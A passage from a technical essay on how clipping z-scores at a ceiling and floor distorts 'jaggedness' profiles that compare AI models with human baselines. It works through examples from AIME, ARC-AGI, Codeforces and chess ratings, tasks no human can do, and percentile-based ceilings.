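Clipping limits the influence of any single task on a profile's average. If a profile has N tasks, the largest possible change to one clipped score is from −C to C. This changes the total by 2C and the mean by

2C / N

With C at 3, one task can move the mean by at most 1.2 in a profile of five tasks, 0.6 in a profile of ten and 0.3 in a profile of twenty. Raw z-scores have no such limit. If one of ten raw scores rose from 1 to 40, the raw mean would rise by 3.9 and the clipped mean by 0.2.

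Clipping limits how far any one task can move the mean, but it does not correct for a lopsided choice of tasks. If an evaluator splits coding into five closely related tasks, a strong coder's scores on them can together move the mean five times as far as a single task could.

### The highest reachable z-score

On many tests the ceiling never comes into play, because the model runs out of marks first. If a test has a maximum score M, the highest reachable z-score is

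(M − μ) / σ

and, if the minimum is zero, the lowest is −μ/σ. The table applies this to the two tests in Morris and colleagues' worked example, along with some variations.

| Test and human baseline | Human mean | Human SD | z-score for zero | z-score for full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, contest participants | 6.24 of 15 | 3.5 | −1.78 | 2.50 |
| ARC-AGI-1, SD in the worked example | 64.2% | 22.8% | −2.82 | 1.57 |
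| ARC-AGI-1, minimum SD across people | 64.2% | 33.4% | −1.92 | 1.07 |
| AIME, invented sample of all adults | 1 of 15 | 1.5 | −0.67 | 9.33 |
| Invented clock-reading test | 90 of 100 | 4 | −22.5 | 2.50 |

According to the paper's figures, no model could reach 3 or −3 on either test, so clipping changes none of the four published z-scores in the example meant to illustrate it. Gemini 3 Pro's z-score of 2.29 on the mathematics test is already close to the top of its range, with only 0.75 of a point left to gain.

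A test's maximum score loses information much as a fixed ceiling does, but at a different z-score for each test. On the worked example's figures, the leading models' 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 is a z-score of only 1.50. A reader who expected the scale to run to 3 could mistake this near-perfect result for a moderate strength. A model with full marks on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 for mathematics and 1.57 for puzzles, so it would look almost one human standard deviation better at mathematics.

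Raising C would not help, because the test cannot measure ability beyond a score of 15 out of 15. Only a harder test could do that. A less able group of people would raise the highest reachable z-score, as the invented adult sample does, but two models with full marks would still get the same z-score.

Whether the ceiling lowers any scores can vary between editions of a contest. Relative to the students who took the first version of the 2010 AIME, a perfect score of 15 would have had a z-score of about 3.5. With C at 3, scores of 14 and 15 would both have been clipped to 3.

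On an easy test, the human mean is close to the maximum score, so a model can score far below the mean but only slightly above it. The reverse is true of a hard test. A profile made up mostly of hard tests will therefore tend to show a model's strengths more fully than its weaknesses.

### Scales with no maximum

Ratings for chess players and competitive programmers have no fixed top score, so the ceiling has more work to do there. Most are versions of the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. A player rated R₁ should score

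1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

of the points against a player rated R₂. A lead of 200 points corresponds to about three-quarters of the points.

Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, rates its users in a similar way. *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark built on Codeforces problems, gives the percentiles of all human Codeforces ratings in November 2024. The median was 1,073, the 99th percentile was 2,157 and the highest rating was 4,009. These percentiles imply a mean of roughly 1,057 and a standard deviation of roughly 450, so a ceiling three standard deviations above the mean would be a rating of about 2,400.

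Researchers place models on the same scale by treating them as contestants. Codeforces rates each problem's difficulty after the contest, so that a person with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) uses these difficulties to find the rating that best fits the problems a model solved and failed. *CodeElo* submits the model's programs to the site, calculates a rating for each of 54 contests, and averages them. The remaining error is about 50 rating points, or 0.11 in z.

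In February 2026, Business Today (2026) reported a Codeforces rating of 3455 for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Against the 2024 distribution, its raw z-score is about 5.3 and its clipped z-score is 3. A person rated 2410 also gets 3, although the Elo formula would give them about a 1 in 400 chance of beating the model. The top-rated human gets 3 as well, with a raw z-score of about 6.6 and an expected 96% or so chance of beating the model. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) had estimated that its o3 model would rank among the top 200 active participants, with the best people still much stronger, a difference that clipping would also erase.

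The skill level at which scores reach the ceiling depends on the group of people used as the baseline. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) counts only active participants and places a rating of 2400 in their top 1%. In the *CodeElo* figures for all rated users, 2157 is enough for the top 1%. Both groups are far better at programming than the general public, so a baseline of ordinary adults would put the ceiling at a much lower level of skill.

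Even these scales need problems hard enough that models fail some of them. If a model solved every problem it attempted, a higher rating would always fit the results better, so no finite rating would fit best. *LiveCodeBench Pro* avoids this by combining the results with a prior assumption about likely ratings, so the less often a model fails, the more its rating depends on that assumption.

The same problem is more extreme in chess. Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analysed the August 2025 list of the International Chess Federation (FIDE), which had 201,015 players with a mean rating of 1744.63 and a standard deviation of 225. A ceiling three standard deviations above the mean is a rating of about 2420. The median grandmaster, rated 2484, and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2839 with a raw z-score of 4.86, both clip to 3, although Carlsen would be expected to take about 89% of the points in a match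 between them.

Chess programs, or engines, are stronger still. *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (Howard, 2026) reports that Carlsen's 2882 from May 2014 remains the highest human rating ever, and that players widely consider the best engines far stronger than any human. In early 2026, Berserk 13 ranked tenth in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, a list for fast games between engines, with a rating of 3641. If that rating were on FIDE's scale, its z-score would be 8.4.

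But it is not on FIDE's scale. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper about a chess engine that taught itself to evaluate positions, explains that ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, and that engines had played too few games against FIDE-rated people to link the two pools accurately. Engine lists also differ from one another. CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines, rated Stockfish 18 at 4103 in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

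Clipping keeps this uncertainty from affecting the score. Berserk's rating could be 1,200 points too high by FIDE's standards and its clipped z-score would still be 3. An evaluator only needs to know that the engine is well above 2420, which nobody doubts. Calculating the raw z-score would require converting engine ratings to human ones, and there may be no reliable way to do that.

### Valleys below the floor

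The floor also hides how far a model falls short of people. On the invented clock-reading test, scores of 78, 50 and 0 have z-scores of −3, −10 and −22.5. All three clip to −3, so a model that misreads about a fifth of clocks gets the same bar in its profile as one that cannot read a clock at all.

Clipping could affect real results. On ClockBench, which tests reading analog clocks, GPT-5.4 scored about 39 percentage points below people. If the standard deviation across people is less than about 13 points, GPT-5.4's z-score is already below a floor of −3. A later model could then be much worse at reading clocks, or considerably better, and still get the same clipped score.

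Morris and colleagues justify clipping mainly by pointing to vastly superhuman results and tasks that people cannot do, which support a ceiling more than a floor. For safety and usability, how far a model falls below people may matter more than how far it exceeds them, because users are likely to assume that a capable model can do what nearly everyone can.

There is still a good case for a floor. When a test is so easy that people average 99 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 1, a model that scores 95 has a z-score of −4. Few users would notice that shortfall, but without a floor a handful of such tests could dominate the profile. The floor and ceiling need not be the same distance from zero. An evaluator who worries more about hidden weaknesses could set the limits at 3 and −6, though the 2C/N bound would then become 9/N.

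Human scores can have their own floor. FIDE raised its minimum rating to 1400 in 2024, and Lichess' *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (2025) shows players clustered at 1400 because of the rule, regardless of skill. The lowest possible z-score on the August 2025 list is therefore −1.53, so even a program that played almost at random could not show a deep valley. Thimons points out that the list also omits the many casual players who never enter rated tournaments.

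An evaluator can keep most of the information lost to clipping by printing the raw z-score beside each clipped bar, or at least by marking the bars at a limit. If a test has a maximum score, the chart should also show the highest and lowest reachable z-scores, so that readers can tell a moderate result from a perfect one.

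## Tasks that few humans, or none, can do

Some tasks have no usable raw z-score. Clipping makes an infinite score finite, but it does not solve every problem a very hard task can cause.

| Human results | Model's result | Raw z-score | Clipped z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scores zero | Above zero | Infinite | C |
| Everyone scores zero | Zero | Undefined | Undefined |
| None collected | Any | Missing | Missing |
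| A few people succeed | Success | Large but finite | Often C |

### When everyone scores zero

Suppose a test gives people five seconds to multiply two 40-digit numbers in their heads, and everyone scores zero. The human mean and standard deviation are then both zero, so a model that gets 70% of the answers right has a z-score of 70/0. This is undefined, but the z-score grows without limit as the standard deviation shrinks towards zero, so it is reasonable to treat it as infinite. Clipping then reduces it to C. A model that got only 1% of the answers right would also get C, because any score above zero gives an infinite z-score.

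If the model also scores zero, its z-score is 0/0. Clipping doesn't fix this, because an undefined value is neither above the ceiling nor below the floor. Software can hide the problem. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, returns "not a number" for 0/0. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false, so Python's built-in min(3, z) returns 3, and the published formula gives the model the maximum z-score even though it scored zero on the task. If the programmer writes min(z, 3) instead, the same model gets −3.

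A score of 0 makes more sense, since the model did as well as the average person. But zeros affect the jaggedness index, which is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores. The earlier invented profile of 2 and −2.5 has an index of 2.25. Adding two tasks that neither people nor the model can do, each scored 0, lowers the index to 1.60, though the model's abilities are no more even. It is better to leave such tasks out until a model can do them.

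### When there are no human results

If nobody has taken a test, it has no human mean or standard deviation, so the model's z-score is missing, not infinite. Human baselines are often missing; about half of the image benchmarks that Kang and colleagues examined had none. Plotting C for these tests would show a superhuman result without any human data, so the bar should stay blank.

An evaluator can sometimes safely assume that people would fail a test, such as 40-digit multiplication, without running it. The profile should still mark that score as an assumption, because the same reasoning is much riskier for tasks like finding software flaws, where a few specialists may be extremely good.

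### When a few people succeed

On a single pass-or-fail task, a pass counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and p is the share of people who pass.

1. The human mean is p.
2. People who pass are 1 − p above the mean, and people who fail are p below it. The average squared distance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The standard deviation is therefore √(p(1 − p)).
3. A model that passes has a z-score of (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)), or √((1 − p)/p).
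4. A model that fails has a z-score of −p / √(p(1 − p)), or −√(p/(1 − p)).

| Share of people who pass | Raw z, model passes | Clipped at 3 | Raw z, model fails | Clipped at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.10 | −9.95 | −3 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 | −3 | −3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10% | 3 | 3 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 3 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 3 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

With C at 3, a model gets the same score for doing a task that one person in ten can do as for one that nobody can do. On the first task, one person in ten scores at least three standard deviations above the mean, the largest share any distribution allows. On a bell curve, the share is only about one in 740.

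Similarly, a model gets the floor score of −3 whether it fails a task that 90% of people pass or one that everyone passes.

Combining several tasks into one test can greatly change a model's z-score. Suppose a test has 25 questions and 10% of people can answer each one. If the same 10% answer all of them, a perfect score has a z-score of 3, the same as a correct answer to a single question. If success on one question is unrelated to success on the others, people's total scores vary much less, and a perfect score has a z-score of 15.

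A small sample can also make a task look impossible. If a share p of the population can pass, the chance that n randomly chosen people all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p still plausible at 95% confidence. After 12 failures out of 12, as many as 22% of people might be able to pass, and a successful model's true z-score might be only 1.9. An evaluator needs 29 failures out of 29 to rule out a pass rate of 10% or more and be confident that the model belongs at a ceiling of 3.

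### The mirror case in Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, a test of elementary questions that Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, has the opposite problem, because people can do nearly all of it. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original "seed" question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout. The researchers collected human results only for the seeds, a quarter of the questions. Four people answered each seed independently. They could use pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, but no calculator, web search or AI.

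The researchers used the human results to help decide which questions to keep in the exam. Of 315 candidate seeds, they removed 64 that fewer than three of the four people had solved. A quality audit then removed another 115. On the remaining 136 seeds, 90.8% of people's answers were right.

If each question were a separate task in a profile, the pass/fail formula would give these z-scores:

| Questions | People who solved each one | Model passes | Model fails |
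|---|---|---|---|
| 86 seeds | 4 of 4 | Undefined | −3 after clipping |
| 50 seeds | 3 of 4 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 408 variants | No human results | Missing | Missing |

Most seeds therefore give either an undefined score or the lowest possible one. Kelly and colleagues had each model answer every question six times. On a seed that all four people solved, a model that failed once would get −3, the same as a model that failed every time. On 60 of the 86 such seeds, at least one of the 18 models failed at least once.

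The difference between −3 and −1.73 depends on a single person's answer. If 80% of the population can solve a question, a model that fails it should get −2, but there is a 41% chance that four randomly chosen people will all solve it, which would give the model −3. The models' results don't support such a sharp division either, since the models averaged 89% on the seeds that all four people solved and 93% on the others. Four people are enough to check roughly that a question is easy, which is what Kelly and colleagues wanted, but far too few to estimate a spread.

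Treating the whole exam as one task avoids dividing by zero on individual questions. But it requires the standard deviation of people's total scores, which cannot be calculated from the number of people who solved each question. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on the full exam, 7 points above the human figure, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 68.7%, about 22 points below it. If the human standard deviation were 5 points, their raw z-scores would be 1.4 and −4.4. If it were 10 points, they would be 0.7 and −2.2, and neither would need clipping. The comparison is approximate because the models also answered the variants, though the stronger models did about equally well on seeds and variants.

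Human pass rates can be low even on tasks that people are able to do. One candidate question asked about an event that never happened, and three of the four people named a real treaty. At that 25% pass rate, a model that noticed the false premise would get a z-score of 1.73, a considerable strength by human standards, but most people could presumably have noticed it too if they had read more carefully. A reviewer blamed human error, rather than faulty questions, for almost all of the wrong answers to candidate seeds.

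### How much these tasks can move the index

Suppose a model matches the human average on every task that people can do, and also succeeds at some tasks that nobody can do. If a share q of its scores are at C and the rest are at 0, the mean is qC. The variance is

q(C − qC)² + (1 − q)(qC)² = C²q(1 − q)

and its square root, the jaggedness index, is

C√(q(1 − q))

If C is 3 and 20% of the tasks are beyond people, the index is 1.2, and that whole value comes from the evaluator's decision to include those tasks. If only 10% of the tasks are beyond people, the index is still 0.90, about the same as the 0.91 that Morris and colleagues calculate for Gemini 3 Pro in their two-task example.

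The index peaks at 1.5 when people can't do half of the tasks, and is back to 1.2 when they can't do 80% of them. A model that scores C on every task has an index of 0, which means it is perfectly smooth by this measure.

Real models also vary on ordinary tasks. If a model's scores on those tasks average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, its index is 1. When enough non-human tasks are added to make up 20% of the profile, the index rises to 1.5 if the model succeeds at them and falls to 0.89 if it fails and gets 0 on each.

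An evaluator can find as many of these tasks as they like. The blog post *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* describes a proposed test of superintelligence in which an AI writes questions that even experts with search engines, spreadsheets and other AI models cannot answer. The AI must have the answers, and people must be able to understand and check them. Commenters pointed out that such questions can be easy to write. Anyone can choose a secret message, scramble it with a hash function, which is designed to be practically irreversible, and ask for the original. They know the answer without being able to solve the problem. One suggested fix is to require that another AI can solve it.

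Morris and colleagues say that the framework used to choose tasks heavily affects how much extreme and non-human results matter. A list based on human cognitive abilities will contain few tasks that people can't do, while a list based on what businesses use AI for could contain many, such as checking a million documents overnight. The indices from two such lists are not comparable, even for the same model and ceiling.

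### Keeping, dropping or changing the comparison

Giving these tasks a score of C keeps the spikes visible. This matters for safety because people may not have prepared for an ability that no person has. For example, Morris and colleagues describe an unexpected jump in automated detection of software flaws, which could endanger power grids or banks before defences catch up. But the profile shows the same bar for such an ability as for one that a tenth of people share.

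Dropping tasks that few or no humans can do makes the index easier to interpret, because every remaining score is measured against a spread of human scores. But it would also leave the model's most unusual abilities out of the profile. A reasonable compromise is to calculate the index without these tasks and list them beside the profile, with the model's results in their original units.

Another option is to choose a stronger human baseline, such as people using tools. With a computer, nearly everyone could multiply two 40-digit numbers. But if they all scored 100%, the standard deviation would be zero again, and a model that made one mistake would get the lowest possible z-score. If the tools include AI models, the baseline also changes with every new release, so scores from different years are no longer comparable.

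Teams can do things that no member could do alone, but using them as the baseline also makes rare skills more common in it. If 10% of people can solve a problem and a team succeeds whenever one member can, 34% of randomly chosen teams of four will solve it. A model that solves it has a z-score of 1.4 against these teams, instead of 3 against individuals. With teams of 25, the pass rate is 93% and the z-score is 0.3. The evaluator would have to choose a team size and recruit many teams, because each team supplies only one score.

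Record holders are a natural comparison for tasks at the edge of human ability. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* makes this comparison using a series of increasingly selective American mathematics contests. About 7,000 students a year qualify for the AIME, or one in 600 of a birth cohort of 4.1 million. An American gets a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad about once every two years, or one in 8 million. The post converts these rarities to positions on a bell curve, about 2.9 and 5.1 standard deviations above the mean. The pass/fail formula would give about 24 and 2,800, because it scores everyone as either 0 or 1, with no underlying range of ability.

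The bell-curve figures are easier to read, but they measure how many people achieve something rather than how many could, and most of the cohort never enters these contests. One level is membership of the national olympiad team, which has six places however many students are good enough. The highest level is a perfect olympiad score. Two Chinese AI systems achieved this in July 2026, and the contest cannot measure how much further their abilities extend.

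### Persuasion and other open-ended tasks

All of these options assume the evaluator can say what counts as doing the task. In chess, winning is well defined, and the best programs are clearly superhuman. Persuasion is much harder to define. One persuader may be good at shifting weakly held opinions and another at changing firm beliefs. Getting someone to agree in a survey is different from getting them to give up smoking. Results may also depend on whether the persuader knows anything about the listener, and whether the listener knows the persuader is an AI.

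Each version of the task needs its own human baseline, and the same model can get very different scores on them. In an invented example, professional canvassers shift weakly held opinions by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and firm beliefs by 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1. A model that shifts weakly held opinions by 12 points and firm beliefs by 1 point has z-scores of 4 and 0. Clipping lowers the 4 to 3, so a single bar labelled "persuasion" could show anything from 0 to 3, depending on how the evaluator combined the two scores.

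"Superhuman" could also mean better than the average adult, better than most professionals or better than anyone alive. A model's score also depends on the scale of the task. People can supply a baseline for changing one person's mind in one conversation, but nobody can hold ten thousand such conversations in an hour. A model that could do so would score at the ceiling even if it were no more persuasive than an average person.

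## Choosing the ceiling: a round number or a human percentile

C limits how large any spike in a profile can look. Morris and colleagues use 3 in their formula, but they suggest setting C at the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance to make the choice less arbitrary. On a normal curve, those percentiles are 2.33 and 3.09 SDs above the mean, which they round to 2.3 and 3.1. A ceiling of 3 falls between them, at about the 99.87th percentile.

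An evaluator can turn a percentile into a ceiling in two ways. A normal anchor looks the percentile up on the normal curve, so the 99th percentile gives a C of 2.33 on every task. An empirical anchor uses the human results for the task itself. If Q is the actual score at the 99th percentile, then

C = (Q − μ) / σ

Clipping at this C has the same effect as capping the model's raw score at Q before standardising it, since

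min(C, (x − μ)/σ) = (min(Q, x) − μ)/σ

If the ceiling is the 99th percentile of human performance, a model that beats the person at that percentile gets the same score as that person. The z-scores in the jaggedness paper come from the normal curve, so the ceiling is probably meant to come from it too, although "performance in the 99th percentile" could also refer to the observed human scores.

The choice of ceiling could change the result of their worked example. Under a normal distribution, their figures for the 2025 AIME put the 99th percentile at 14.4 points out of 15. Gemini 3 Pro's 14.25 points are just below that, so neither Gemini model's score needs clipping. The normal 99.9th percentile is 17.1 points, which is above the maximum possible score. But Balunovic and colleagues put the top 1% of participants at 12.7 points. If that is the lowest score in the group, the empirical ceiling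 is a z-score of about 1.8, and clipping gives both models the same score. If it is the group's average, the ceiling is even lower. The two sets of figures may not be compatible, since the source of the SD of 3.5 is unknown.

### The two anchors on a real distribution

The 2010 AIME allows a cleaner comparison. The 6,528 students across its two versions had a mean score of 4.92 and an SD of 3.22, based on MAA's counts. The table shows the top four scores and how each ceiling would affect them.

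| Score | Students | Share with this score or higher | Raw z | Normal 99th (C = 2.33) | Actual 99th (C = 2.51) | Actual 99.9th (C = 2.82) | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 109 | 3.2% | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 13 | 72 | 1.5% | 2.51 | 2.33 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 14 | 22 | 0.4% | 2.82 | 2.33 | 2.51 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.08% | 3.13 | 2.33 | 2.51 | 2.82 | 3 |

The normal curve puts the 99th percentile at 12.4 points, but 1.5% of students scored higher, and the actual 99th percentile is 13 points. The curve is more accurate further out. It puts the 99.9th percentile at 14.9 points, and 0.08% of students scored higher. The actual 99.9th percentile is 14 because students can only get whole points.

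These actual percentiles are the lowest scores that at least 99% or 99.9% of students did not exceed. Only 98.5% of students scored below 13, so an evaluator who wants a ceiling higher than at least 99% of students' scores has to choose 14. On this test, that change in definition raises the ceiling from 2.51 to 2.82, a larger change than the 0.18 difference between the normal and empirical anchors.

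The floor needs its own percentile, taken from the bottom of the distribution. In all, 394 students (6%) scored zero, so the 1st percentile is zero points and an empirical floor would be a z-score of −1.53. A normal distribution would put the 1st percentile at −2.33, or about −2.6 points, which no student could get.

### How wrong the normal curve can be

The AIME results are fairly close to normal near the top. Other tests can be much further from it, and a result known as Cantelli's inequality sets the limit. If Z is the z-score of a randomly chosen person, then for any positive v

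P(Z ≥ v) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²)

*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) proves this in one line, using only the mean and the SD.

1. Z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average of (1 + vZ)² is 1 + 2v × 0 + v² × 1, or 1 + v².
2. For everyone with a z-score of v or more, 1 + vZ is at least 1 + v², so (1 + vZ)² is at least (1 + v²)².
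3. If a share s of people are in that group, they alone contribute at least s(1 + v²)² to the average. Everyone else contributes zero or more.
4. So s(1 + v²)² cannot exceed 1 + v², and s cannot exceed 1/(1 + v²).

With the ceiling v at 2.33, as many as 15.6% of people could score at or above a ceiling meant to mark the top 1%. With v at 3, the limit is 10%. Pinelis (2010), in *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli*, describes the distribution that reaches the limit. It has only two values, v and −1/v, as z-scores on a pass/fail task would.

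The limit is lower if we know something about the shape of the distribution. Ion and colleagues prove that for any distribution with a single peak, the limit is 4/9 of Cantelli's, provided v is at least about 1.3. The table applies their formulas to two ceilings. Its last column gives the ceiling needed to guarantee that at most 1% of people are at or above it.

| What the evaluator knows about human scores | Largest share at or above 2.33 | Largest share at or above 3 | Ceiling that guarantees 1% or less |
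|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mean and SD | 15.6% | 10% | 9.95 |
| Symmetric | 9.2% | 5.6% | 7.07 |
| Single peak | 6.9% | 4.4% | 6.59 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.71 |
| Normal | 1% | 0.13% | 2.33 |

A guarantee that holds for every distribution shape therefore requires a ceiling of about 10. On the 2010 AIME, that ceiling would equal a score of 37 points, and the maximum is 15, so it would clip nothing. On a task with no maximum score, it would let one extraordinary result dominate the profile, and clipping is meant to prevent that.

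These limits describe the worst case, and most real tests should do better. The usual problem is skew, when most people have low scores and a few have very high ones. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of skew in simulations for the nuclear industry, where engineers often have to estimate how many objects exceed a safety threshold from few measurements. The simulations drew 5,000 samples from a skewed distribution with exactly 5% of values above the threshold, then used each sample's mean and SD and the normal curve to estimate that share. The estimate was too low for 68% of samples with 10 measurements and 71% of samples with 30. The extra data did not help because much of the error came from assuming the wrong shape.

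When human scores on a test are skewed, a ceiling set by assuming a normal distribution tends to be too low. More people then score above it than its nominal percentile implies, so a model with a clipped score of 2.33 may be less exceptional than it looks.

A ceiling of 3 does have some meaning of its own. Manufacturers use a "three-sigma rule", under which at least 95% of a product's measurements fall within three SDs of the mean. Blatman and colleagues note that the rule depends on the distribution having a single peak. Under that condition, the share outside the limits is at most 4/(9 × 3²), or 4.9%. A ceiling of 3 and a floor of −3 therefore cover at least 95% of people on any single-peaked test, but this is much less precise than naming a percentile.

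### How many people an empirical ceiling needs

An empirical anchor avoids assumptions about shape but needs far more data than a mean and an SD. If an evaluator tests n randomly chosen people, the chance that all of them are below the true 99th percentile is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one person above it, the evaluator needs

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which requires n to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or 299 people after rounding up. For the 99.9th percentile the number is 2,995. Engineers call this Wilks' formula.

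| People tested | Chance that someone is above the 99th percentile | Chance that someone is above the 99.9th | Standard error of the 99th percentile, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 1% | too few to estimate |
| 63 | 47% | 6% | too few to estimate |
| 299 | 95% | 26% | 0.22 |
| 946 | over 99.9% | 61% | 0.12 |
| 2,995 | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.07 |
| 6,528 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.05 |

The first two rows are the sizes of each group in *AwarenessBench* and of the final sample in *PICon*. Neither is large enough for a 99th-percentile ceiling. The ARC-AGI-1 study had 946 people, enough for the 99th percentile but not the 99.9th.

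With 299 people, the top score is a safe upper limit for the 99th percentile but a poor estimate of it. If scores are normally distributed, the top score typically has a z-score of about 2.83, well above the 99th percentile's 2.33. The top score also depends on one person, who may have misunderstood the rules or used a chatbot. Burnell and colleagues raise a similar problem with requiring an AI system to match the best person in a sample, since it is hard to say how uncertain a maximum is. An evaluator who would rather use the second-highest score as the limit needs 473 people.

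Larger samples allow a tighter limit, but the limit must always be one of the observed scores. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) calls this a major weakness of Wilks' method because it often makes the limits more extreme than necessary. With 1,000 people, for example, the fifth-highest score has a 97.1% chance of being at or above the true 99th percentile. The sixth-highest has a 93.4% chance, so an evaluator who needs 95% confidence has to use the fifth.

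The last column of the table applies to direct estimates of the percentile when human scores are normally distributed. The share of a sample of size n that falls below the true percentile p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by the height of the normal curve at that percentile converts it into SDs, giving 3.73/√n for the 99th percentile and 1.25/√n for the median. The curve is low at the 99th percentile because few people score that high, which is why *Design and other methodological considerations*, a guide to building growth charts for babies, warns that extreme percentiles are much less precise than the median.

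If scores are normal, calculating the 99th percentile as μ + 2.33σ is more precise than estimating it directly. The calculation has a standard error of 1.93σ/√n, and a direct estimate needs nearly four times as many people to match it. With a small baseline, an evaluator may therefore have to choose between an anchor that assumes a normal distribution, which could be wrong, and an empirical anchor that is mostly noise.

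Publishers of psychological tests routinely collect samples large enough to estimate the 99th percentile. *Improving confidence intervals for normed test scores* simulates samples of 501, 1,001 and 2,001 people, which it describes as typical sizes. But the simulated tests compare people with others of the same age, which leaves far fewer people for each comparison. The paper also examines no percentiles more extreme than the 5th and 95th. Even a sample of 2,001 people would have only an 86% chance of including someone above the 99.9th percentile.

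### Ties and rare skills

A large sample does not help if the test cannot separate the best people. On the 2010 AIME, every percentile from about the 98.5th to the 99.6th corresponds to the same score, 13, so moving the ceiling from the 99th percentile to the 99.5th would leave it at 13.

When more than 1% of people get full marks, no score beats 99% of people, so the 99th percentile does not exist under that definition. Under the other definition, it is a perfect score, so the ceiling equals the highest reachable z-score and never clips anything. This would happen on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where a third of people solved all five they tried. A normal anchor would be no better there, because with the minimum SD of 33.4 percentage points it would put the 99th percentile at 142%, above a perfect score.

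When a skill is rare enough, the empirical ceiling can give a model a below-average score for having it. Suppose 2% of people can do a pass/fail task. The score at the 99th percentile is a pass, and the ceiling is √(0.98/0.02), or 7. If only 0.5% of people can do it, 99.5% fail, so the score at the 99th percentile is a fail. The ceiling falls to −0.07, and a model that passes gets a clipped score slightly below the human average.

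Defining the percentile as a score that beats 99% of people fixes this case, but it raises the ceiling to 14.1. Neither −0.07 nor 14.1 is a sensible limit. A ceiling based on a human percentile suits tests with many possible scores and people spread across them, while a pass/fail task needs either a fixed ceiling or to be left out of the profile.

### Whose 99th percentile

A percentile also depends on who is in the baseline, so "99th percentile" can mislead in the way Romero and colleagues describe for "human level".

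MAA's 2010 table also sorts students by their score on the qualifying contest, so we can measure the effect on a single test. Of the 6,528 students, 374 had scored at least 130.5 out of 150 on that contest. These students did better on the AIME, though the division is rough because the qualifying contest had two versions of different difficulty.

| | All 6,528 students | The 374 with the highest qualifying scores |
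|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.92 | 7.97 |
| SD | 3.22 | 3.13 |
| Normal 99th percentile | 12.4 points | 15.3 points |
| Actual 99th percentile | 13 points | 14 points |
| Empirical ceiling | 2.51 | 1.93 |
| Highest reachable z-score | 3.13 | 2.25 |

A perfect score would be clipped to a z-score of 2.51 against all the students and 1.93 against the strongest. In the stronger group, no score could reach a ceiling based on a normal distribution, but an empirical ceiling would still clip scores of 15. The empirical ceiling is lower for the stronger group, even though it represents a higher raw score, because that group's mean is much closer to the maximum.

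Burnell and colleagues recommend a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, because many real tasks depend on things people learn at school. This group falls between the jaggedness paper's two options, all adults and experts.

Testing conditions can matter as much as the choice of people. The published human accuracy on V*, a benchmark of questions about images, is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues could not reproduce it. Their participants averaged 60.6% even when they saw the question first and had unlimited viewing time, though on a sample of 96 questions with only two answer options each. No human percentile can be more than about one percentage point above the published mean if that mean is right, whereas the 99th percentile could be up to 39 points above the lower one.

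### The percentiles in Levels of AGI

An earlier framework with the same lead author uses the 99th percentile. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed "Levels of AGI", which rates AI systems by their performance and the range of tasks they can do. Above the lowest levels, the performance thresholds are percentiles of adults with the relevant skill. For writing in English, for instance, it compares systems with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

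The next table converts the thresholds to z-scores on the normal curve and to scores on the 2010 AIME. The students who took the exam are a reasonable stand-in for people with the skill, although they were not adults.

| Level | Threshold | Normal z-score | Score on the 2010 AIME | Raw z-score of that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile | 0 | 4 | −0.29 |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | 1.28 | 9 | 1.27 |
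| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile | 2.33 | 13 | 2.51 |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | None | None | None |

With the ceiling at the 99th percentile, a clipped bar would mean that the model has reached at least Level 4 (formerly called "Virtuoso") on that task. This ceiling would also tie jaggedness profiles to a scale that some readers already know.

The drawback is that Levels 4 and 5 get the same score. The framework places the chess computer Deep Blue at Level 4 and the modern chess program Stockfish at Level 5, but both would clip to C, as would about 2,000 of the 201,015 people on the chess federation's August 2025 list. A 99.9th-percentile ceiling would reduce that number to about 200 people, but would still not separate the best of them from a program that beats them all.

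No percentile ceiling can mark Level 5, because a score better than everyone's has no finite z-score on the normal curve. A test may also be unable to show that a model has reached Level 5. Five students had perfect scores on the 2010 AIME, so no model could have scored higher than every student.

### Comparing the options

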